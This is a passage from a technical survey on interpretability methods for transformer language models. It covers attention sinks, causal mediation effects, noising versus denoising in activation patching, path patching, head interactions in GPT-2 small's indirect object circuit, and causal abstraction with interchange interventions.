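Competition can also make a position matter a great deal even when it has no useful content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that several language models give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Their explanation for these "attention sinks" is that a head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

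Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens available to its attention. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. They attribute the high perplexity without the first tokens to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator, which shifts the remaining weights far from their usual values.

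*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tests a sink's value separately from its role in the competition for attention. In a controlled setting where attending to the first token let a head write nothing, zeroing that token's value had little effect, but removing the token and rescaling the other weights disrupted the output. This is the opposite of Edin and colleagues' example, in which removing a score had no effect even though the position's value mattered.

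Masking a score can have a small effect for reasons other than rescaling. In a model that controls a robot, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that masking the first token's score changed the final action less than zeroing its value did, from all 15 starting states. Directly after the attention layer, however, masking caused the larger change on average. The smaller effect on the action must therefore have arisen later in the computation, not from other positions making up for the lost contribution.

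Some forms of attention let each position's weight depend only on its own score, so masking one of two identical positions would remove its contribution and leave the other's weight unchanged. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports on models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with a sigmoid function in place of softmax. Without normalization, these models had no attention sinks and a comparable loss, but sinks returned when the weights had to sum to one. However, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier evidence that softmax generally trains more stably and performs better.

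Removing attention sinks doesn't necessarily eliminate competition between positions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes newer designs in which a gate can reduce a head's output to zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. But if the head computes its attention weights with a softmax, the positions still share a denominator.

### Where modularity fails

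Competition between positions is compatible with modularity if the causal model has a separate equation for each score and each weight, because masking a score then overrides only that score's equation. Normalization is likewise compatible with modularity when the model includes the divisor.

If a description leaves out the scores and keeps only the weights, the weights can't all be set independently, because they must sum to one. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) discusses variables of this kind. Total cholesterol is the sum of several types, so nobody can set the total and each type to arbitrary values. An instruction to lower the total is also ambiguous, since one could lower any of the types. "Stop the head from attending to John" is similarly ambiguous, because it doesn't specify where the weight should go. Masking the score for "John" divides its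 weight among the other positions in proportion to their weights, but an experimenter could also give all of it to "Mary" or delete it.

*Phenomenological Causality* distinguishes constraints that hold by definition from those produced by a replaceable mechanism. For example, the hours a person spends on work, sleep, exercise and everything else in a day add up to 24 by definition. Attention weights sum to one because the program divides by their total, so a researcher can overwrite one weight and leave the total at 0.5. But if a label refers to the share of a head's attention that a position receives, the shares sum to one by definition, and changing one share must change at least one other.

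Modularity fails more clearly when an explanation gives each score a fixed effect on the answer. In Edin and colleagues' example, the first score makes no difference while the second is intact, but it does make a difference once the second is removed. This happens because the effect of a_j depends on the weights and values at every other position, as the gradient formula shows. Methods that hold attention weights fixed avoid this problem, but they cannot explain why the head attended where it did.

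## Direct, indirect and interaction effects

Backups, erasers, shared divisors and competing attention scores all make one component's effect depend on the state of others. Epidemiologists faced the same problem when they tried to divide a treatment's effect among the routes by which it works. Activation patching measures quantities they had already defined, and their definitions help explain why two ways of patching the same head can give very different results.

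### Dividing the effect of a treatment

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable on one of the routes from the treatment to the outcome. Let Y(x, m) be the outcome under treatment x with the mediator set to m, and let M(x) be the value the mediator takes by itself under treatment x. With 1 for "treated" and 0 for "untreated", the main effects are

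total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

controlled direct effect = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the controlled direct effect, every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin, m. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this idea to a 1986 paper by Robins, an epidemiologist. For the natural direct effect, each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl notes that Robins and Sander Greenland had used essentially the same criterion in 1992. For the natural indirect effect, patients don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This effect has no controlled version, because fixing the mediator, aspirin, can't block the drug's direct effect.

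If a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and recovers only after taking both, the drug's total effect on recovery is 1. Its natural direct effect is 0, because the drug doesn't work without aspirin, and its natural indirect effect is 0, because aspirin doesn't work without the drug. In a linear system these two effects would add up to the total effect, but here the whole effect comes from the drug and aspirin acting together.

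Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring natural effects would require testing the same patients with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. In activation patching, researchers can do the equivalent by running the same neural network on both prompts.

In this setting, the change of prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator. The direct effect is the part of the prompt change's effect on the answer that bypasses the component, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through it, including any that then goes through later layers. A component's own direct effect on a logit is a different quantity, which includes only the path straight from the component to the output.

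### Two quantities called the natural indirect effect

Pearl's natural indirect effect measures how the outcome changes when the mediator changes while the patient stays untreated. The mediator can also be changed while the patient stays treated, which gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). For the patient who needs both drugs, this second version is 1, while Pearl's is 0. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* allows either version under the same name.

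Vaidyanathan and colleagues (June 2026) follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in using "natural indirect effect" only for the version in which the patient stays treated. They call Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect". *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses the same convention.

If the clean prompt is the treatment, noising (corrupting a component in a clean run) measures Vaidyanathan and colleagues' natural indirect effect, and denoising (restoring a component in a corrupted run) measures the pure indirect effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the original prompt as the baseline, so noising measures the natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense. "Noising effect" and "denoising effect" are less ambiguous names because they make clear which run receives the patch.

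In these terms, Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the noising effect, even in non-linear systems. For the patient, this gives 0 + 1 = 1. Adding the natural direct effect to the denoising effect generally gives the wrong total.

### Path patching

Both kinds of patch let every later component respond. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues use it to measure how one head, the sender, affects a receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value input, or the final residual stream:

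1. They run the model on the original prompt and on a new one, and save the activations.
2. They run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the new prompt and freezing every other head at its original output. MLP layers and normalization recompute their values.
3. They save what the receiver reads in this run.
4. They run the original prompt once more, insert the saved input at the receiver, and let everything after it respond.

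When the receiver is the final stream, the second step of path patching freezes the backup and negative heads, so they can't respond. The three name movers could therefore show large effects under path patching even though ablating all of them barely lowered the score.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't. In the first, component A affects the output C only through component B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and amplifies or cancels A's signal. Path patching can tell them apart because only the second has a direct path from A to C.

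Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They copy every shared part of the computation until each path has its own copy of the input, and then corrupt only the copies on chosen paths. Suppose component A doubles the input x, component B squares the sum of x and A's output, and the score adds up x and both outputs. With a separate copy of x for each path, the score is

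(2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀

When every x is 1, the score is 12. Corrupting x₃ to 0 blocks the path through A and then B, and lowers the score by 8. Corrupting x₂, which feeds directly into B, lowers it by 5. Corrupting both lowers it by 9 rather than 13, because B squares the sum of its inputs from the two paths. Path patching can isolate the effect of each path, but these separate effects need not sum to the joint effect.

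Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model. In this account, the heads' queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and their keys come from a previous-token head. These paths explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through which first-layer heads pass on information from their own positions raised the figure to 48.6%.

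An ordinary intervention replaces a component's output for every part of the network that reads it, whereas path patching gives different parts different versions of the output. Pearl defined path-specific effects in this way, and suggests that controlling the inputs to mechanisms is more fundamental to causation than fixing their outputs. Path patching does control inputs, but the result is still a mixture of two runs that no single prompt would produce.

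### Interaction with the rest of the stream

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between the noising and denoising effects. C is a component's output, and R is the rest of the stream that later layers read with it. In the three made-up networks below, C and R are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Score | Both clean | Only C clean | Only R clean | Both corrupted | Denoising effect of C | Noising effect of C | Interaction |
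|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C + R | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C × R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger of C and R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

They define the interaction from the four scores in each row:

interaction = both clean − only C clean − only R clean + both corrupted

It follows by subtraction that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

A positive interaction means that C has a larger effect when the rest of the stream is clean, and a negative interaction means that it has a smaller one. The total effect is the sum of C's denoising effect, the corresponding effect of R alone, and the interaction.

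Every component in a transformer has a bypass of this kind, because the residual stream carries earlier information past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Later layers receive the sum of the head's output and the bypass. Any non-linear step can then make the effect of the head's output depend on the bypass, and vice versa.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues connect this to a known obstacle called a recanting witness, a variable that lies both on the route under study and on a route around it. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that researchers usually can't identify natural effects when such a variable exists. That result applies when the equations are unknown. Researchers who have a network's weights can calculate any of these effects exactly, but even an exact noising effect includes the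 interaction.

### Head 9.9 and the rest of the circuit

To see how large interactions are, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. The corrupted prompt in each pair had three unrelated names in place of the original ones. The table shows how much selected heads changed the margin between the correct and the wrong name.

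| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowered the margin by only 0.294, so it ranked 12th. Noising head 9.6, a name mover, raised the margin, so that head ranked 142nd of 144. A researcher who used only noising might conclude that head 9.6 pushes the model away from the right answer.

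The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. When a patch makes head 9.9 write "Mary" in a corrupted run, the text contains no "Mary" for head 10.7 to find and suppress or for the backup heads to copy. In the clean run, head 10.7 and the backups can all respond to the loss of head 9.9. If so, the denoising effect is large because the heads that normally compensate can't act. Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

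Denoising has the opposite weakness. It misses most of the heads that, like 5.5, help the model detect that "John" appears twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that the corrupted prompts have no repeated name for these heads to detect. Even if restoring the heads' signal redirected the name movers, there would be no "Mary" to copy. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 of 144 heads by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising.

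These figures are averages across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the effect's average size. A head's average interaction may therefore be a poor predictor of its interaction on any particular prompt.

### Curvature and the distance between prompts

The interaction is how much the effect of restoring the component differs between a clean and a corrupted bypass. Its size depends on how curved the later computation is. Suppose the score is z², where z starts at 0, restoring the component adds 3 to z, and a clean bypass adds 2. The interaction is (25 − 4) − (9 − 0) = 12, which equals 3 × 2 multiplied by the second derivative of z², which is 2. If the score were linear in z, the interaction would be zero.

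For vectors, let δ_C and δ_R be the changes in the component and the bypass between the two prompts, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Cᵀ × (average of H) × δ_R

|interaction| ≤ length of δ_C × length of δ_R × greatest curvature

The average and maximum curvature are taken over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the score add. Changing the score can change the interaction, because the score is part of the function. For example, effects that add in logits generally don't add in probabilities.

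The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree better when the two prompts produce similar activations. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each effect and correlated the rankings.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
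| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two indirect object results for GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence, because only the corrupted prompts differ. The low correlations are harder to interpret because they cover every head, including many with almost no effect, so part of the disagreement could come from changes in rank among heads that hardly matter. But important heads change rank too, as head 9.6 did when it fell from 2nd to 142nd.

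If prompts are chosen to be similar in order to avoid interactions, noising can miss relevant heads. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, though one of them ranked second when the names were unrelated. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so it tests the heads that detect repetition less thoroughly.

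Interactions are also rare in some of the networks that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs compiled with Tracr, and in 99 of them every interaction was practically zero. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interactions arise only when one operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, such as when it compares two counts. A method can therefore do well on compiled models without being able to handle the interactions in GPT-2.

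### Interactions among sets of components

Patching several components at once adds interactions among them. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the indirect effect through the first of two mediators already has eight versions, depending on the states at which one holds everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues organize such effects by starting from the clean run and corrupting components in sets. For two components A and B,

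joint effect = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + interaction of A and B

With more components, the sum gains a term for every pair, every set of three, and so on. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million such terms, too many to measure separately.

A positive term here means that each component matters more once the other is corrupted, as with backups, while a negative term means that it matters less, as when one head relies on another's signal. These signs are the reverse of those for a component and its bypass. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative terms, as expected for heads that work in sequence.

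A positive interaction term also appeared outside this circuit. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should give higher probability to endings above 32. Ablating its second MLP layer lowered the score for later years by 0.374, and ablating its third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects. The two layers' functions evidently overlap, which tests of single layers would not show.

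Gong and colleagues use a similar expansion without calculating each term. The change in a candidate head's effect when the three name movers are missing combines seven terms: three for pairs of heads, three for sets of three and one for all four. They also found that removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Why ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

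Vaidyanathan and colleagues' most surprising result is that ablating the 26 heads in the circuit did more damage than ablating them together with the 118 heads outside it. Replacing the circuit's outputs with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the margin by 4.75 on average, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

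| Circuit heads | Effect on the margin of ablating the other 118 heads |
|---|---|
| Intact | −1.44 |
| Ablated | +1.08 |

The other heads help the model when the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing. In the expansion, the separate losses of 4.75 and 1.44 and the interaction of −2.52 add up to the joint loss of 3.68, apart from rounding.

The model usually favors the indirect object by a margin of about 3.56. A loss of 4.75 makes it favor "John" by about 1.2, while a loss of 3.68 brings the margin close to zero. The model may favor "John" in the first case because the other heads still receive the clean text, where "John" appears twice, and without the S-inhibition heads nothing corrects for the repetition. Whatever the reason, the label "helps to identify the indirect object" fits these 118 heads only while the circuit is intact.

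### Which heads are backups?

The same measurements raise doubts about the best-known backup heads. The four that behave most like name movers all have negative interactions with the rest of the model, which might suggest that they stand in for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by corrupting the three name movers together and measuring how much each backup's noising effect grew.

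| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact network | Noising effect | Growth without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.260 |
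| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly responded to the loss of the name movers. Among the backups, head 11.2 responded most. It normally works against the right answer, but it began to support it. Negative name mover 10.7 changed even more, from −1.25 to +0.27, which is a larger shift than the combined growth of all eight backups.

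These results seem to conflict with the co-ablation experiments, in which the eight backups tripled their contribution and ranked well above most other heads. But the tripling is a total for the group, so a few heads could account for most of it. The methods also differ. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros and measured changes across the whole vocabulary, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from corrupted prompts and measured only the margin between two names. A head could pass Gong and colleagues' test by changing the scores of words other than those names.

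Wang and colleagues' criterion did not require a head's effect to have grown, so their list of backups could include a head whose contribution stayed the same. McDougall and colleagues define a backup more strictly, as a head that starts to behave like another head in response to that head's ablation. Judged by the margin, heads 9.0 and 10.1 look more like minor name movers than backups in this sense. The classification of head 10.10 is less certain, because Ahmad and colleagues found that it responded when they changed the name movers in steps.

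### Removing interactions or studying them

Researchers who want one number for each component might prefer the denoising effect because it leaves out the interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that leaving it out can discard what researchers want to understand. For example, clownfish are all born male, and one adult male in a group becomes female. Offspring require both sexes, so the males' entire effect on offspring is an interaction with the mediator, the presence of a female. An analysis that removed interactions would show no effect through either the direct or the indirect route.

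Ikram and VanderWeele divide the total effect into four parts. The controlled direct effect occurs without the mediator, and the pure indirect effect works through the mediator alone. The reference interaction combines the treatment with the level the mediator would have without the treatment, while the mediated interaction combines the treatment with the change it causes in the mediator. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction is the mediated interaction. For the clownfish, it equals the total effect, and the other three parts are zero.

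Similarly, the induction heads' signal affects the answer only if later heads use it and the text contains the right name, so removing the interaction removes nearly all of their effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think a truly modular description of a component's role would have to explain and control for interactions, but guaranteeing this requires an impractical search through combinations. They therefore recommend studying interactions as evidence about how components work together.

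Measuring both effects is better for explaining a circuit, and it takes little more work than measuring one. Noising is enough for a narrower purpose, such as predicting what happens when a single head fails in the intact model. A large gap between the two effects suggests that a head's importance depends on the rest of the model.

But a small gap does not guarantee that a component's effect will stay the same when other components are changed. Head 10.2's interaction with the rest of the model is only −0.07, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could recognize head 10.2 as a backup because Wang and colleagues had identified the name movers and shown that removing them together was worth testing.

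## Whether modularity carries over to simplified causal models

The heads of the indirect object circuit interact in too many ways to list, so researchers propose simpler causal models with a few variables, such as "which name appears twice" and "which name to output". The theory of causal abstraction specifies when such a model correctly predicts the results of interventions as well as ordinary runs.

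### Two routes to one prediction

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses a gas to illustrate consistency between a detailed causal model and a simplified one. A physicist could predict how heating affects temperature and pressure by calculating the new motion of every molecule and deriving both quantities from those motions. Alternatively, the physicist could intervene directly on a model that contains only temperature and pressure. The two models are consistent if both methods give the same answer.

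The comparison needs two maps. A state map τ turns each detailed state into values of the high-level variables, and an intervention map ω turns each permitted intervention on the detailed system into one on the simple model. For every permitted intervention i,

τ(detailed state after i) = state of the simple model after ω(i)

Rubenstein and colleagues call this relation an exact transformation. They also require every high-level intervention to have a counterpart in the detailed system. If a researcher can add one detailed intervention to another, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts.

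The simple model is modular by definition, because it consists of structural equations and setting a variable replaces only that variable's equation. Whether the network behaves the same way is an empirical question. The equation above has to hold for interventions on each high-level variable and on several at once.

Whether modularity carries over to a simplified model can depend on which interventions are permitted. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) compares a model in which X₁ causes X₂ with one in which the two variables have separate causes. The permitted interventions set only X₁ in the first model and always set both variables to the same value in the second. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. Setting X₁ alone in the second model would reveal the difference, but that intervention is not permitted.

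Some restriction is still necessary. In another of their examples, a simple model replaces 99 voters with the vote totals of three groups. Making one voter switch sides doesn't correspond to setting a group's total to any particular value, because the total also depends on the other voters. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) excludes such cases by listing the allowed interventions.

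Beckers and Halpern let the state map determine which interventions match, to stop these lists from hiding real differences. They call an abstraction "strong" if every possible intervention on the high-level variables has a matching low-level intervention. A strong abstraction is "constructive" if each high-level variable also has its own, non-overlapping set of low-level variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that these sets matter because agreement between two models under all matching interventions need not show where the detailed system represents each high-level variable.

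### Ambiguous interventions

Suppose two components write h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and later layers compute y = h₁ + 3 × h₂ = 9. A researcher describes the components with two new variables, A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₂. The simple model

y = A + 2 × B

is then correct on every ordinary run. It has no equation linking A and B, so raising A by 1 should leave B alone and raise y by 1.

| Change to the components | A | B | y |
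|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Raise h₁ by 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Raise h₂ by 1 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Raise h₂ by 1 and lower h₁ by 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Raising A through h₁ gives the predicted result, but raising it through h₂ changes B as well. The instruction "set A to 6" is therefore ambiguous. To change B alone, the experimenter must also adjust h₁ to keep A at 5, as in the last row. A constructive abstraction cannot contain both A and B, because h₂ would belong to both.

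Total cholesterol once caused this problem in medicine, in an example from Spirtes and Scheines that Rubenstein and colleagues retell. Researchers assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total includes LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets could raise it equally and have opposite effects on the heart. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a model with the arrow reversed, in which heart disease causes total cholesterol, also makes false predictions about interventions.

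One remedy is to specify which part adjusts to produce the new total. Suppose a patient's total cholesterol is 200, made up of 120 LDL, 50 HDL and 30 of a third type, VLDL. In the framework of Beckers and colleagues, an intervention can set the total to 220 and disconnect only the equation for LDL. HDL and VLDL then keep their values, so LDL must be 140.

The same ambiguity can arise with attention heads. A simplified model might use one variable for the total support for "Mary" that name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 write. Head 10.7 suppresses names that earlier layers have predicted. It can read what heads 9.6 and 9.9 write, but not what head 10.0 writes, because head 10.0 is in the same layer. Raising the total through head 9.9 can therefore increase head 10.7's suppression of "Mary", while raising it by the same amount through head 10.0 cannot. A model that contains only the total can't predict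 both results.

A sum works as a causal variable if it doesn't matter which part changes. If y were h₁ + h₂, the researcher could drop B and still predict y correctly from A after any change to either component. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general result, that in a linear system with many causes and many effects, one can replace the causes with their average and the effects with theirs if every cause has the same total influence on the effects.

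### Grouping a component with its backup

If an abstraction fails with separate variables, merging them can fix it. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 10,000 black and white pixels. One variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too, so the two counts cannot be set independently. Replacing them with a single count of the black pixels in the combined area gives a strong abstraction.

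We can apply the same idea to a primary head P and its backup, which writes max(0, 1 − P). Let G be their sum:

G = P + max(0, 1 − P)

G is 1 for any P between 0 and 1. The group therefore keeps its role of supplying 1 to the score after the loss of either part, although each part's contribution can vary from 0 to 1. An intervention on G itself has to set both parts. For example, setting both to 0 makes G equal 0.

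The group is stable only over a limited range. If an experimenter sets P to 2, the backup stays at 0 and G rises to 2. The grouping also hides the information needed to predict the effect of a second ablation. G is 1 whether P is intact or missing, but ablating the backup lowers the score only if P is missing. Someone who knows only G can't tell whether the network still has an unused backup, or ever had one.

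In GPT-2 small, a stable group may have to be very large. The totals below sum the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured on the indirect object task.

| Group | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and eight known backups | 3.09 | 1.68 |
| All 144 heads | 2.32 | 2.07 |

The combined contribution of the name movers and their known backups falls by almost half when the name movers are removed. The total for all 144 heads falls by only 11%, but saying that the attention heads favour the right name explains very little. A smaller group that included the negative name movers might be more stable, since those heads oppose the right name less after the ablation. The group's role would then be a balance between support and opposition, which is harder to describe than copying a name.

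### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test a proposed abstraction with interchange interventions, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition. A simple algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens digits and any carry. It carries a one for 27 + 64, which gives 91, but carries nothing for 18 + 11. An interchange intervention that replaces the carry value in the first calculation with the one from the second changes the first answer to 81.

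The experimenter makes the matching swap in the network by activation patching. They copy the activation thought to hold the carry from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64, and check whether the network now answers 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The test is stricter than an ordinary patching experiment because the algorithm predicts a particular answer for each swap.

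Swapping one variable at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose a network stores the same bit in three places and answers by majority vote. A researcher proposes that the first two copies, V₁ and V₂, do not affect the answer. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the other input is 0.

| Values swapped | Three stored copies | Network's answer | Proposed model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
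| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V₁ | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V₁ and V₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proposed model passes every test on a single variable, for either value of the original bit, but fails whenever a joint swap changes both copies. A network with backup heads can produce similar results.

Testing every joint swap quickly becomes impractical, since ten variables already have 1,023 non-empty combinations. Researchers therefore sample them, and the sampling rule affects what the score means. In one scheme that Asiaee analyses, the experimenter swaps each variable with probability p. With ten variables, only 26% of the tests swap two or more variables if p is 0.1, compared with 99% if p is 0.5. Asiaee treats the two settings as tests of different claims. A high score at p = 0.1 is mainly evidence about single swaps and only weak evidence about whether the simple model's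 modularity extends to joint interventions.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, look for conditions under which a few tests guarantee the results of many others. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate models, runs an intervention for which the models predict different results, and discards those that predicted the wrong one. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost can distinguish the remaining models. If the original set included the true model, every remaining model correctly predicts the results of all permitted interventions up to that cost.

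For networks that classify images of coloured digits, the procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average. But when a network could bypass a unit that all the candidates relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees. In a transformer, the residual stream provides a route around every component, so a researcher can't safely assume that the true model is among the candidates.

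### The non-linear representation dilemma

So far, each high-level variable has corresponded to particular neurons or components. Networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations. The last row of the table for A and B is an example of this method. It changes B while holding A fixed, which requires changing both h₁ and h₂.

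*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case that needed such a map. Researchers had trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". They couldn't match the steps of a simple algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match them to groups of coordinates after rotating a layer's coordinate system.

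More flexible maps can find more complicated representations, but they can also make the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input.
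- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Since each input produces a different activation, the map can assign that activation whatever values the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can convert the new values into an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The theorem covers only swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, but these are the interventions researchers normally use.

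The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. For the indirect object task, the algorithm had one variable, which recorded which of the two names was repeated. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random, untrained weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

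Linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can make the network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't use.

### What the maps do to modularity

Geiger and colleagues point out that interventions obtained through an alignment map always combine properly, so one can change a high-level variable and leave the others as they were. But the theorem implies that if the map is unrestricted, practically any network has a simple model that is modular in this sense, so the model's modularity is no evidence about the network's components.

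One of their circuits shows how this can happen. The algorithm for the relation task computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In the circuit, D₁ checks whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use the result. D₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four objects. We can still recover the algorithm's variables by defining B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ are equal.

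Setting B₁ to "match" while leaving B₂ free then requires the experimenter to fix D₁ and also replace D₂'s function with one that checks only the second pair. At the high level this is an intervention on one variable, but in the circuit it changes the equations of two components, one of which affects nothing. The simple model is modular only because its interventions are allowed to rewrite other parts of the circuit.

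Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, since the map gives complete control over the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and they expect this only if the map uses representations that the network uses. In their view, the right restriction on maps may differ between tasks and kinds of system.

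Some evidence supports using generalization as a test. The maps for the indirect object task had low accuracy on names that were absent from their training data. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

### Linear maps can also mislead

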